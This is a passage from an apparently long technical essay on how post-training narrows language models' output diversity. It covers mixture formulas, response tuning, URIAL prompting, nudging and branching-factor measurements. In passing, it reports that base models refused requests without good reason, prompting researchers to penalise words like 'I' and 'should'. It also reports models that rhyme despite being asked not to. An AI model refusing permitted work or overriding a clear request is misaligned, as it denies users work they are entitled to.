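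However, Hiremath and Hiremath's z is what the person meant, while a base model's P(z|x) reflects which documents contain such a sentence. The 10% chance of a quiz doesn't mean that one asker in ten wants one. A person reading the jumper question would be almost certain that it was a request, while the base model gives that only a 40% chance. So even if they are right about ambiguous requests, the base model's mixture is not the one an assistant should preserve.

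The premise also depends on someone asking for something. A novelist who pastes in the first page of a story may only want plausible continuations, and for that purpose the different pasts and futures in janus's account are the reason to use the model.

The premise that other interpretations contain no answers is the weakest of the three. A forum thread about a wine stain is likely to contain advice, including some that direct answers don't give. Suppose that two of the eight threads include a reply suggesting that the owner dye the jumper dark red, which none of the four direct answers mentions. The base model would make that suggestion in one sample out of sixteen and Model A never would, although Model A has lost no answers by the measure in the table. The problem is greater for questions about politics, religion or how to live, because the people who write advice columns, forum replies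 and official leaflets tend to hold different opinions. If post-training keeps only one kind of text, it may also keep only the opinions common in that kind of text.

Still, the base model's mixture is a poor sample of human opinion. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models only capture what people are likely to write, on websites that are easy to crawl. A user who wants to know what forum members would say can also ask a post-trained model. The loss would be serious if that model could no longer write the dyeing suggestion even on request.

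The principle that an assistant should do what the person asked can also justify removing some variety among answers. In a comment under janus's post, Paul Christiano, who had worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, gave the example of a user asking whether something is true when the model assigns it an 80% probability. A base model might answer "Yes" four times out of five and "No" the rest of the time, whereas an assistant is meant to say "Probably" every time. By the formula, this removes 0.72 bits of spread within a single interpretation, but each user learns more from "Probably" than from a randomly sampled "Yes" or "No".

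Christiano added that the OpenAI model under discussion wasn't competent enough to do this and would probably just say "Yes" every time. In that case, the information about the model's uncertainty is lost. He also named situations where the user wants varied outputs, such as choosing a favourite from several attempts or deciding the answer to a problem by a vote across many attempts. A request for one reply doesn't show which of these situations the user is in.

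### Why the same training acts on both

Preference training changes the probabilities of interpretations only by reweighting outputs. Its exact solution scales the probability of every output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. In the mixture, this multiplies the probability of each interpretation by the average of exp(r/β) over its outputs. It also changes the proportions among outputs that share an interpretation, unless they all have the same reward.

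Suppose the reward model in the jumper example scores outputs only on whether they are answers. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, scoring answers 0.25 higher than other outputs raises the share of answers from 40% to 99%. The four methods remain equally likely, so the result is almost exactly Model A. But if one method also scores 0.165 higher than the other three, its share of the answers rises from 25% to 90%, as in Model B. With a lead of only 0.05, its share would be 48%, and 1.83 of the original 2 bits of entropy would remain.

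To remove unwanted interpretations while keeping most of the variety among answers, training therefore needs a reward model that scores good answers almost equally. Its scores for answers and quizzes must differ by several times β, while its scores for good answers must differ by less than β. This seems unlikely when labellers rank several answers to the same question, since ranking is meant to find differences between them. Real training runs may stop well short of the exact solution, though, which would leave more variety in both interpretations and answers.

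*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that post-training seems to steer a model towards low-entropy paths that the base model already contains, without fundamentally changing what it can produce. This fits the formula, which only reweights existing outputs. But answering the question and giving the base model's most likely method for removing wine are both existing paths, so the finding is compatible with both Model A and Model B.

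Christiano also pointed out that a reward model scores one response at a time, so its score can't depend on how often the language model gives that response. People's preferences do depend on this, since a user might be happy with any of the four methods but not want the same one on every attempt. He argued that such a reward would make it extremely hard for a model to learn a reasonable randomised strategy, although it might eventually do so with far more labels.

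### Conversational goals

Other comments under *Mysteries of mode collapse* proposed a version of the mixture in which z is a goal. A commenter called xuan suggested that a language model first samples a conversational goal and then chooses words to pursue it. Human feedback narrows the distribution to goals consistent with the feedback so far. If labellers rate responses on a single scale of goodness, only goals that score well on that scale remain. The model then produces less gibberish but loses much of the range of goals that people have.

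On this account too, post-training mostly acts on z, but the result is harmful because some of the lost goals were worth having. The account also predicts less collapse if labellers judge responses on several scales, such as how interesting, helpful or accurate they are, and training imitates the spread of those judgements.

gwern agreed with xuan and distinguished between two kinds of uncertainty. One is about which person the model is supposed to be, and the other is about chance events that this person reports, such as the result of a coin flip. In gwern's view, post-training removes the first, because the model becomes certain that it is the assistant, and leaves the second in place. In terms of the formula, I(Y;Z|x) shrinks to almost nothing, and the variety that belongs to the assistant's own answers survives.

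Christiano replied to xuan that an unprompted base model does something like choosing a random goal and then optimising it, but that this is a bad way to respect a plurality of goals. He argued that it would be better to let people pick the goal, or to optimise a combination of several, because a random draw from web text gives a user somebody else's goal. The argument is convincing for a single user with a single question. But it doesn't show that current training lets people do either, and a model that has settled on one goal may be bad at pursuing another when someone asks.

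Some training methods are meant to let people choose z. gwern suggested attaching an identifier for each labeller to the training data, so that users could later ask for responses in the manner of a particular labeller, or of an invented one. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a model with a small set of codes, each of which stands for a strategy. The training objective rewards high entropy over all responses together and low entropy once the code is fixed. This maximises the mutual information between response and code, so that users can get variety by changing the code. Each strategy is a way of carrying out the request, so here the spread over z is useful variety. Losing a high I(Y;Z|x) is therefore harmless only if the values of z are things like quizzes and threads.

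Another commenter objected that goals can't explain everything in janus's post. The post reports that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number, and no obvious goal makes 97 the best choice. The commenter preferred Christiano's guess that post-training largely shifts probability to the outputs that were already most likely under the base model, which would narrow both answers and interpretations.

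That guess has problems too. If post-training only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a higher temperature should largely undo it. janus tried this on the question "are bugs real?", to which text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no single answer. A commenter who checked the probabilities found about 36% for that evasive reply and about half for a plain statement that bugs are real. In janus's samples, little changed at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text quickly turned into nonsense without first becoming varied and sensible. Christiano himself expected fine-tuning to do something slightly more sophisticated than scaling.

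A correction to the post complicates all of these explanations. janus had assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, but it probably wasn't. OpenAI's documentation described supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had given the top score for overall quality. Those scores still use a single scale of goodness, so xuan's argument still applies in a modified form. But the evidence no longer shows what reinforcement learning in particular does to a model's goals.

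gwern's later page on *mode collapse*, a common name for diversity collapse, takes a less forgiving view than the coin-flip comment. It maintains that the effects of instruction training go beyond turning the model into an assistant, and gives the example of models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes. Someone who asks for an unrhymed poem has made the kind of text clear. If the model rhymes anyway, the fault lies in P(y|z,x), the term that post-training would have to leave mostly alone for the loss to be harmless.

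## Experiments that make a base model answer without teaching it answers

If post-training mainly changes how a model interprets a prompt, the base model should already have most of what an assistant needs. In the mixture, P(z|x) would put little probability on answering, but the answers under that interpretation, P(y|z,x), would already be good. A small push towards answering in general, with no information about which answer fits which question, should then produce a rough assistant. Several groups tested this in 2023 and 2024 by leaving out parts of post-training, and some did no further training at all.

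### Training on answers without the questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a base model that may treat the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as a pattern and continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Ordinary SFT could correct this by teaching the model that the prompt is an instruction to carry out, or by teaching it what desirable responses look like. To test whether teaching desirable responses is enough, they trained models on responses alone, which they call *response tuning*. They took LIMA, a curated set of 1,030 instructions with responses, and replaced every instruction with an empty string.

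AlpacaEval compared the models on 805 varied instructions, with a language model picking the better of two responses to each and a correction for length. Each model was compared with the same base model after SFT on the complete LIMA pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the untuned base model. For OLMo-7B, the win rates were 43.7% and 4.7%.

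The researchers tested two less interesting explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template might have suggested a conversation, but the win rate was still 41.8% when they replaced them with the letters A and B. Some responses also restate the question before answering it, which would give the model part of the missing link between question and answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrite them, and response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time.

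An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran the same kind of experiment with human raters. They trained four base models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and two sizes of Gemma 2) on only the responses from three datasets. Three students rated the models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They rejected 94% to 99% of answers from the untuned models, 2% to 18% from the response-tuned models, and 1% to 14% from models trained on complete instruction-response pairs.

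The figure for untuned models nearly supplies the count missing from the printed GPT-3 samples, since it shows that base models rarely gave an acceptable answer to a bare request. However, the raters also rejected incomplete or repetitive answers, so not all the rejected outputs were quizzes and lists.

An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the training responses. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it but appeared without the unsafe request. The trained models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on complete pairs, although they needed more refusals in their training data to do so. They did not refuse harmless requests substantially more often. Nothing in the training data showed which requests deserved a refusal, so the base models must already have been able to make much of that distinction.

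In another variant, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 passages from news articles instead of answers. The model then responded appropriately to many kinds of instructions, in a concise style like that of the passages. However, GPT-4o had first cleaned up the passages and adjusted their tone, which may have made them more like an assistant's prose, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

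Training on complete instruction-response pairs still helped with exact requirements. On a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 met 77% of them after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. One instruction was to write exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. Both models treated the prompt as a request but differed in how well they carried it out.

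### Can a base model match answers to questions?

Response tuning could only work if the base model already had some way to choose the right answer for each question. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this directly. They took two instructions with their responses and checked whether the model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the other response:

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

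Guessing would be right half the time. Llama-2-7B was right for 80.4% of pairs before SFT on LIMA and 77.4% after. OLMo scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. SFT made the models far better at answering but no better at this kind of matching.

A made-up example shows how making all answers more probable can produce answers to the specific question. Suppose that after the tiramisu prompt a base model gives a probability of 5% to tiramisu recipes, 0.1% to good answers to other questions, and 94.9% to everything else. Response tuning makes all answer-like text more probable, say by a factor of 1,000. After rescaling, tiramisu recipes have 96% of the probability, answers to other questions 2%, and everything else 2%. Recipes dominate the other answers because the base model already made them 50 times as probable, and tuning kept that ratio.

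The ranking test probably understates how well the models match responses to instructions. It compares the probabilities of whole responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a short answer to an unrelated question can rank above a long correct one. Dividing each response's probability by its probability without the instruction, as Holtzman and colleagues did with multiple-choice options, would correct for much of this. However, the wrong response usually concerns a different subject, which makes the test easier, so it doesn't show whether a base model can tell a good tiramisu recipe from one that leaves out the mascarpone.

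### Training on poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still trains a model on a broad range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task, using complete instruction-response pairs whose responses would be bad answers to most questions. They again compared each model head-to-head with the same base model after SFT on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
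|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the name of a dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on chess wrote out a chess game. The other four gave more or less reasonable answers in prose or lists. The models mostly used the style of their training data when a new instruction resembled the training instructions. Models trained on maths problems used the dataset's notation for similar problems. They answered other questions in ordinary prose, but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as the training examples did.

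Poems, programs and sums have little in common except that each fulfills the request before it and then ends. This pattern is plausibly the part of the training that carried over to other questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that training on chess failed partly because almost all games open with one of a few moves. A model trained on them can predict the first tokens of its response without using the question, and once it has written an opening move, the most likely continuation is the rest of the game.

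### Three hand-written rules

Response tuning leaves out the link between question and answer, and single-task training leaves out the broad range of answers. In their last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues removed both, along with the training itself. They wrote three rules that give each token a score at every step, and multiplied the base model's probabilities by the resulting factors:

p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) · exp(r(w)) / Z,

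where r(w) is the sum of the rules' scores for token w and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A score of +1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55.

1. The score of the end-of-text token rises steadily with the length of the response, by 15 points over 250 tokens. After 50 tokens its weight is 20 times as large as in the base model, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
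2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. The negative scores go to the angle bracket and vertical bar that the chat template uses in its markers, and to "I", "We", "What" and "should". The positive ones, all +1, go to line breaks, the exclamation mark, and symbols for lists, indentation and headings.
3. Every token that has already appeared gets a score of −1.5, which cuts its weight to about a fifth.

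With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as it won after the best single-task training. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the end-of-text rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

The rules contain no answers and don't depend on the question's topic, but several discourage particular interpretations. Penalising the template's symbols makes it harder for the model to invent another turn of the conversation. Hewitt and colleagues penalised words such as "I" and "should" because base models used them to refuse without good reason. Their penalty on "What" probably also discourages further questions. In their published code, the repetition rule counts the user's message too. If the model began another "Give me a recipe for" after the tiramisu prompt, it would repeat five words. Assuming each word is one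 token, the penalties would together cut that continuation's weight by a factor of about 1,800 before rescaling.

The results still fall well short of an assistant's. A 24.4% win rate means the LIMA-tuned model gave the better answer about three times out of four. The researchers had also adjusted the rules by hand on 56 practice instructions. Of the three sample responses they print, they consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. The response to the question about state names was a general account of American history.

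### A fixed prompt instead of training

In-context alignment also leaves the weights unchanged, and uses examples in the prompt to make a base model behave as an assistant. The best-known version is URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put in front of every user's question in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It first describes the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and gives general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. Three questions with answers follow. One asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines and suggests talking to someone. The others ask how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. All three answers open with a greeting, and those to the detective and energy questions contain numbered lists.

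Lin and colleagues had GPT models score responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With a simple layout but no examples, the base version of Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33. With URIAL it averaged 4.74, slightly more than the 4.67 of Meta's post-trained version. The base version of Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its official post-trained version, by 4.63 to 4.44, while Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored slightly below its post-trained version. The safety score, which rose from 1.50 to 4.96, inflates Llama-2-70B's average gain from the examples. The model's helpfulness score rose only from 3.70 to 4.72.

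The style of the examples had a large effect. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with plain example answers and 4.33 with URIAL's restyled ones. The researchers had modelled the restyled answers on those of ChatGPT and similar assistants, so URIAL teaches a base model a format that post-training had already made familiar to the judges.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, and includes newer models.

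| Model | URIAL, first turn | Post-trained, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Post-trained, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL led on the first turn only for the first two models, which the original study had also used. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-turn score with URIAL hardly changed, while the post-trained version's score rose by 1.6 points. The newer post-training evidently added something that three examples could not bring out of the base model. URIAL's second-turn scores were low at least partly because its examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still below the post-trained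 version's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin's group had set the temperature to 0, so the model always took the most probable token, and penalised repeated tokens. With the same settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The repetition penalty works much like the third rule in the hand-written adapter, and here too it may have stopped the model from restating the question or continuing a list.

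Zhao's group then varied the contents of the three examples. Mistral-7B scored 6.99 with the full pairs and 6.94 with the answers alone. An and colleagues likewise found that URIAL worked about as well without its questions. With the questions alone, Mistral-7B scored only 5.90, worse than with no examples, perhaps because a prompt containing only questions looks like the start of a list of questions. Its score dropped to 4.13 when Zhao's group paired the questions with answers from unrelated categories. A base model can therefore do without the questions in its examples, but mismatched questions make its answers much worse.

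### Where the two kinds of model choose the same token

Lin and colleagues also examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the chosen token. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

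The differences were mostly near the start of the answers and in words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The words that carried the information were largely the same. For a question whose answer was "Chihuahua", the base model's first choices included that word and the details of the dog's length and weight. The researchers concluded that the knowledge comes from pretraining and that a suitable opening, such as "Thank you for asking! The", is enough to bring it out.

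The method favours this conclusion, though, because the base model never has to begin an answer by itself. By the tenth token, it is continuing an answer that has clearly begun, so the interpretation has been settled for it. The count therefore measures how similar the two models are once both are answering, while P(z|x) would show up in the early differences. Even a small share of differences can matter, since a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the base model did not rank first. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Finding the other 5%, and the better moves to play there, could still be very hard.

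### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These experiments are often cited as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in the 2023 LIMA paper, after training a capable assistant on about 1,000 examples. A "format" in this sense is close to an interpretation, so the hypothesis, if true, supports the view that post-training mostly selects among interpretations.

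Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, dispute it. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when training changes only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities. Changing only that layer made models safer and less toxic, but they still did worse than the fully post-trained versions on maths problems and a test of truthfulness. Other critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a small number of examples.

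The studies above used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of the hypothesis on Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two families of open models from 2025. They took a different approach, asking how many bits of information must be added to a model for it to reach a given score. Those bits could encode a prompt such as URIAL, compressed training examples, or a small set of extra weights. Most of the experiments used base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, which for Olmo 3 is before midtraining adds instruction data.

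Without any additions, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. Adding 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. The best very short additions were prompts, so examples in the prompt still bring out much of the ability in models from 2025. Following precise instructions took larger additions. The base models needed slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check.

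Post-training made the best scores much easier to reach and also raised them. For SmolLM3, the best IFEval score was 49.6% starting from the base model and 70.5% starting from the post-trained one. Post-trained models gained almost nothing from additions beyond about 10,000 bits. Part of this effect may come from direct practice, because the post-training data for both families included the training sets for these tests.

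Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their results as support for the hypothesis, since a megabyte is tiny next to the terabytes used in pretraining. But they first redefined the hypothesis as a claim about how little information a base model needs to do a task well. This makes it testable but drops the idea that what post-training adds is a format. A megabyte of plain text is nearly 200,000 words, which could easily teach new skills as well as a format.

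*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes another test, on newer models, in which the training itself contains no example answers. The researchers applied RLVR directly to base models, using precise instructions as the checkable tasks. Trained this way, the base version of Llama 3.1 reached 88.2% on IFEval, against 92.2% for a version that had gone through SFT and preference training first. For Qwen 2.5, the scores were 87.8% and 89.1%. The models trained directly from the base versions did better on IFBench, a second test of the same kind. Reinforcement learning is a much larger intervention than three rules or a prompt, but these results support the earlier finding that a base model can learn to follow instructions without seeing examples of how to do so.

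### One answer at a time

This evidence supports the claim that base models already connect questions with suitable answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether post-training preserves the variety of answers, because the prompting and tuning experiments mostly score a single response to each question, usually at a temperature of 0, which gives the same response every time. In the jumper example, a model that always recommended the same method for removing wine could do as well on AlpacaEval as one that recommended all four equally often.

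Counting matching tokens has the same weakness. Suppose a base model gives one method a probability of 30% and the other three about 23% each, and post-training raises the first to 90%. Both models rank the same method first, so the position counts as unchanged, even though most of the entropy among the methods is lost.

Raising the temperature to get more varied answers from a prompted base model may lower their quality somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues sampled from Mistral-7B with URIAL at a temperature of 1 and without top-p, its scores dropped noticeably, while the post-trained version scored about the same at every setting. A prompted base model may also lose variety by copying the style of its examples, since an assistant's narrow range of answers could come with that style.

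The three-rule adapter would be useful for studying the variety that training removes. Its rules don't depend on which answer the model gives, so they should leave the base model's proportions among the four wine-removal methods roughly unchanged, apart from favouring shorter answers and new words. It would then be a real-world approximation of Model A. Someone could draw a hundred samples per question from the adapter at a temperature of 1, discard those that aren't answers, and compare the range of methods with that of a fully post-trained version of the same model. Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their results don't include this comparison.

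## Measurements of token probabilities that show where narrowing happens

Token probabilities show how much variety is lost, which single answers do not, and they can be used to test the view that post-training mainly settles the interpretation. The first few tokens usually settle the interpretation, so if this view is right, post-training should remove most of the base model's uncertainty about those tokens. It should leave later tokens about as uncertain as they were in the base model's own answers.

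Chenghao Yang, Sida Li and Ari Holtzman measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration*, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026.

### The branching factor

Their measure is the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. If H is the entropy of the whole output in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, worth about 1.44 bits) and N is its length in tokens, then

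B = exp(H/N).

If a model's outputs have entropy H, measured in nats, then exp(H) is the effective number of different outputs. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N tips, so for outputs of N tokens, B = exp(H/N). For example, eight equally likely outputs of three tokens each have an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, which gives B = exp(2.08/3) ≈ 2. This is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

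This average doesn't show where the branching happens. Yang, Li and Holtzman compare two made-up models that write two tokens each. The first chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step. The second chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step and has no choice at the next. Both have four equally likely outputs and a branching factor of 2, but all of the second model's uncertainty is in the first token. To see such differences, they also calculated the branching factor separately for every five tokens of output.

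An exact figure would require every possible output, so they estimated it from 50 samples per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short samples, they averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities across all steps. This needs too much memory for long samples, so there they averaged the negative log probability of each token the model drew. The expected value of that quantity at each step is the entropy, so the random deviations mostly cancel out as the sample gets longer. In their check, the estimates became steady enough to use within about 20 tokens.

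The estimates tend to be too low because small sets of samples miss rare continuations. When the researchers raised the number of samples from 4 to 64, the estimates kept rising. They advise treating the absolute values as lower bounds and relying more on the ratio between a base model and its post-trained version. The top-p setting lowers the estimates further by excluding unlikely tokens. If a base model turns a question into a quiz only 3% of the time, the token that would start the quiz may never appear, so the method could miss some of the interpretations that matter here.

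### How much narrower, and where

The main comparison is between base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in several sizes, with checks on Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of many academic subjects), continued news articles and story plots, wrote text that had to avoid certain words, and responded to strings of random tokens.

Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. In strongly post-trained models, the reduction was often close to tenfold at the start of the output, from about 12 to 1.2. An appendix describes these two values as averages over the whole output, but they probably apply to the start, because a tenfold reduction doesn't fit the overall factor of 2 to 5. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

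The interpretation account predicts a larger gap at the start, but the choice of interpretation alone can't explain a gap this large. Going from 12 options to 1.2 removes 3.3 bits per token, which would come to more than 16 bits if it lasted for the first five tokens. A choice among 16 kinds of text has an entropy of at most 4 bits, however long the output is. Most of the narrowing in the opening must therefore come from something else, such as losing different ways of starting the same answer. "Try", "To remove" and "The best way" could all introduce the same advice about the wine stain.

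By the same arithmetic, the base model's 4.61 bits in the jumper example would give a branching factor of only 1.07 if each output were 50 tokens long. Real base models have much higher branching factors because almost every sentence can be worded in several ways. The branching factor therefore mostly reflects wording and depends little on the number of different methods or opinions.

On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy with one sample per question was 27.8 for the base model and 16.4 for the post-trained model. The branching factor can hide this difference because a few tokens can decide the answer but hardly change an average over a long explanation.

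The small gap on these questions might also support the interpretation account. The researchers used five worked examples in related tests on the same questions, and if they did the same here, the examples would have shown the base model what kind of text to write. But the lower temperature also reduces the gap, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Which training stage does it

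The researchers also measured how much each training stage reduced the branching factor when the task was stories. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

A second set of models came from RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, two open projects for preference training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study, reports a branching factor of 4.05 for the base model and 2.35 after SFT. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, while PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used in place of DPO, lowered it to 2.19. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preference data from the updated model kept some of the variety that ordinary DPO removed.

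SFT teaches a model to answer rather than continue a document, so a large effect at that stage fits the interpretation account. But it doesn't show that only interpretations were lost. The drop from 4.05 to 2.35 is a loss of about 0.79 bits per token, or about 390 bits over a 500-token story. The choice between a story and some other kind of text could directly account for only a few of those bits.

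Settling on one interpretation could still have a large indirect effect. Once a model has begun an assistant's answer, every later sentence may be more predictable than in a forum thread, just as Model A's average entropy within an interpretation fell when it stopped writing lists and threads. This explanation holds only if the base model's own assistant-like text has a low branching factor, which the nudging experiments examine.

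### Nudging

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, introduced a way to get assistant-like answers from a large base model without training it. A much smaller post-trained model supplies a word wherever the base model is unsure. The method works as follows:

1. The base model writes tokens as long as its most likely next token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small model reads the question and the answer so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
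3. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program adds all of it and stops. Otherwise, it adds only the first word.
4. The base model continues from the new text until it is unsure again.

The threshold works because base models are usually unsure at the places where post-trained models write something different. Fei and colleagues marked each position where the post-trained model's preferred token was outside the base model's top three. More than 80% of these positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11% of all positions. This adds to Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison by suggesting that the base model's uncertainty predicts where the two kinds of model will differ.

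Averaged over eleven tests, the base version of Llama-2-70B scored 33.8% and the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 42.5%. Together they scored 57.9%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter chat model's 56.7%. The small model usually supplied only about 10% of the tokens, mostly words such as "Great" and "Here" or list numbers.

A few words can settle how a model interprets a question. In one example, the question was how many slices of apple three people ate in total if the first ate one slice and each of the others ate one more than the person before. The base model added 1 + 1 + 1, answered 3, and then repeated the question. With nudging, the output began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", reached the right answer of 6, and stopped.

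Yang, Li and Holtzman used the same method to measure the branching factor. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each output, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct added a word when the base model was unsure. On a set of ordinary user requests, most of the added words came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. It dropped more slowly on MMLU. The researchers take this as support for their view that the base model already contains the low-entropy paths.

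The best evidence here for the indirect effect is that the base model's probabilities become more concentrated after a few words from an assistant, with no change to the model's weights. Those words don't contain the answer, so they probably act by making clear what kind of text the model is continuing.

However, nudging can also affect which answer the model gives. Suppose the base model has written "The best way to remove the stain is to use", and the four methods begin with different words and are equally likely. Its top probability is 25%, which is below the usual threshold, so the small model chooses the method. If it always prefers the same one, the result resembles Model B, which lost most of its variety of answers. The branching factor would be lower whether nudging had narrowed the interpretation or the answers. A better test would add only a fixed opening, such as "Here is how to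 do it", and let the base model write the rest.

This pair of models is also a poor choice for showing that the ability comes from the base model. Fei and colleagues found that nudging Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse on many tests than the small model alone. On school maths problems, the base model scored 39.7%, the small model 73.3% and the two together 68.5%. The researchers attribute this to the small model's post-training, which strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding as well as format. The effect on branching could still be real, but the more predictable output may not contain the base model's best answers.

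### Narrowing without post-training

The branching factor also falls as base models generate text without nudging. Part of the fall could come from the model settling on an interpretation as its text accumulates, since thirty tokens of a recipe leave little doubt about what comes next. But the branching factor also falls when the prompt is a random string, which contains no request to interpret.

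In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 output tokens with random tokens and let the model continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. They conclude that the downward trend mostly comes from a model conditioning on its own output, and that post-training lowers the overall level and makes the early fall steeper. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two models at the same point in the output, since the slope by itself is not evidence that post-training settles interpretations.

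The gap between base and post-trained models is largest at the start, but post-trained models also react less to later surprises. In one test, a model planned a task and then received a message about its progress. In the role of a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package, for example, it might be told either that all was well or that a cart was blocking its route and its grip was unstable. The branching factor was higher after bad news than after good news, but the difference was smaller in strongly post-trained models and sometimes close to zero. If post-training only settled the kind of text at the start, a later surprise should open up about as many options as it does in the base model. The weaker reaction suggests that post-training also narrows how models respond within a settled interpretation, although a model that is better at the task may simply have fewer sensible ways to continue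 after a change of plan.

### What else the first tokens decide

The opening of an answer often contains the answer. In Christiano's example, a user asks whether something is true, and the first word may be the whole reply. The first tokens can also determine whether the model refuses, which side of a debate it takes, or which topic it writes about. A large fall in branching at the start could therefore mean that the model produces fewer quizzes, greetings or opinions.

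Yun and colleagues asked post-trained models to "generate a random news" item 1,024 times and sorted the headlines by topic. The topics included sports, health and politics when the models were given the bare instruction, but nearly all the headlines were about science when the chat template was used. The first few words of a headline usually determine its topic, so this narrowing would appear at the start of the output, even though every headline follows the instruction.

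### Different prompts for the two kinds of model

In their comparisons, Yang, Li and Holtzman put the prompts for post-trained models in the official chat templates but gave the base models plain text. The gap between the models therefore combines the effects of the new weights and the template. Yun and colleagues found that the template lowers entropy in the early steps of generation even when the weights stay the same, so it probably accounts for some of the fall from 12 to 1.2.

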